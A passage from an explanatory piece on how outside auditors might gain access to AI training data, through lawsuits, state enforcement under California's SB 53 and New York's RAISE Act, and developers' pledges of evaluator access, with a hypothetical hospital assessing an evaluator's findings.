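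Lawsuits have produced the deepest access to training data so far, but courts grant it to people who are suing, for evidence relevant to their claims, so this route isn't open to an auditor who isn't suing. California's attorney general could bring a case against a developer whose training data summary was inadequate, though that would probably lead only to a better summary. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

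The newer American safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require an inspection of the training corpus. Hattingh describes them as requiring frontier developers to disclose how they mitigate catastrophic risks, with exemptions for trade secrets. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan might examine the training data indirectly if, for example, the developer promised to filter out text about biological weapons, but the plan is unlikely to cover slander.

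Some developers have also pledged to give outside evaluators access. That access helps answer questions about origin only if it covers the training data. An evaluator could test unreleased models, interview staff and read internal reports but still be unable to search the training data for the retracted article. Before relying on her findings, the hospital should ask whether she could search the corpus, whether it included data from every training stage, and whether she was free to publish what she found.
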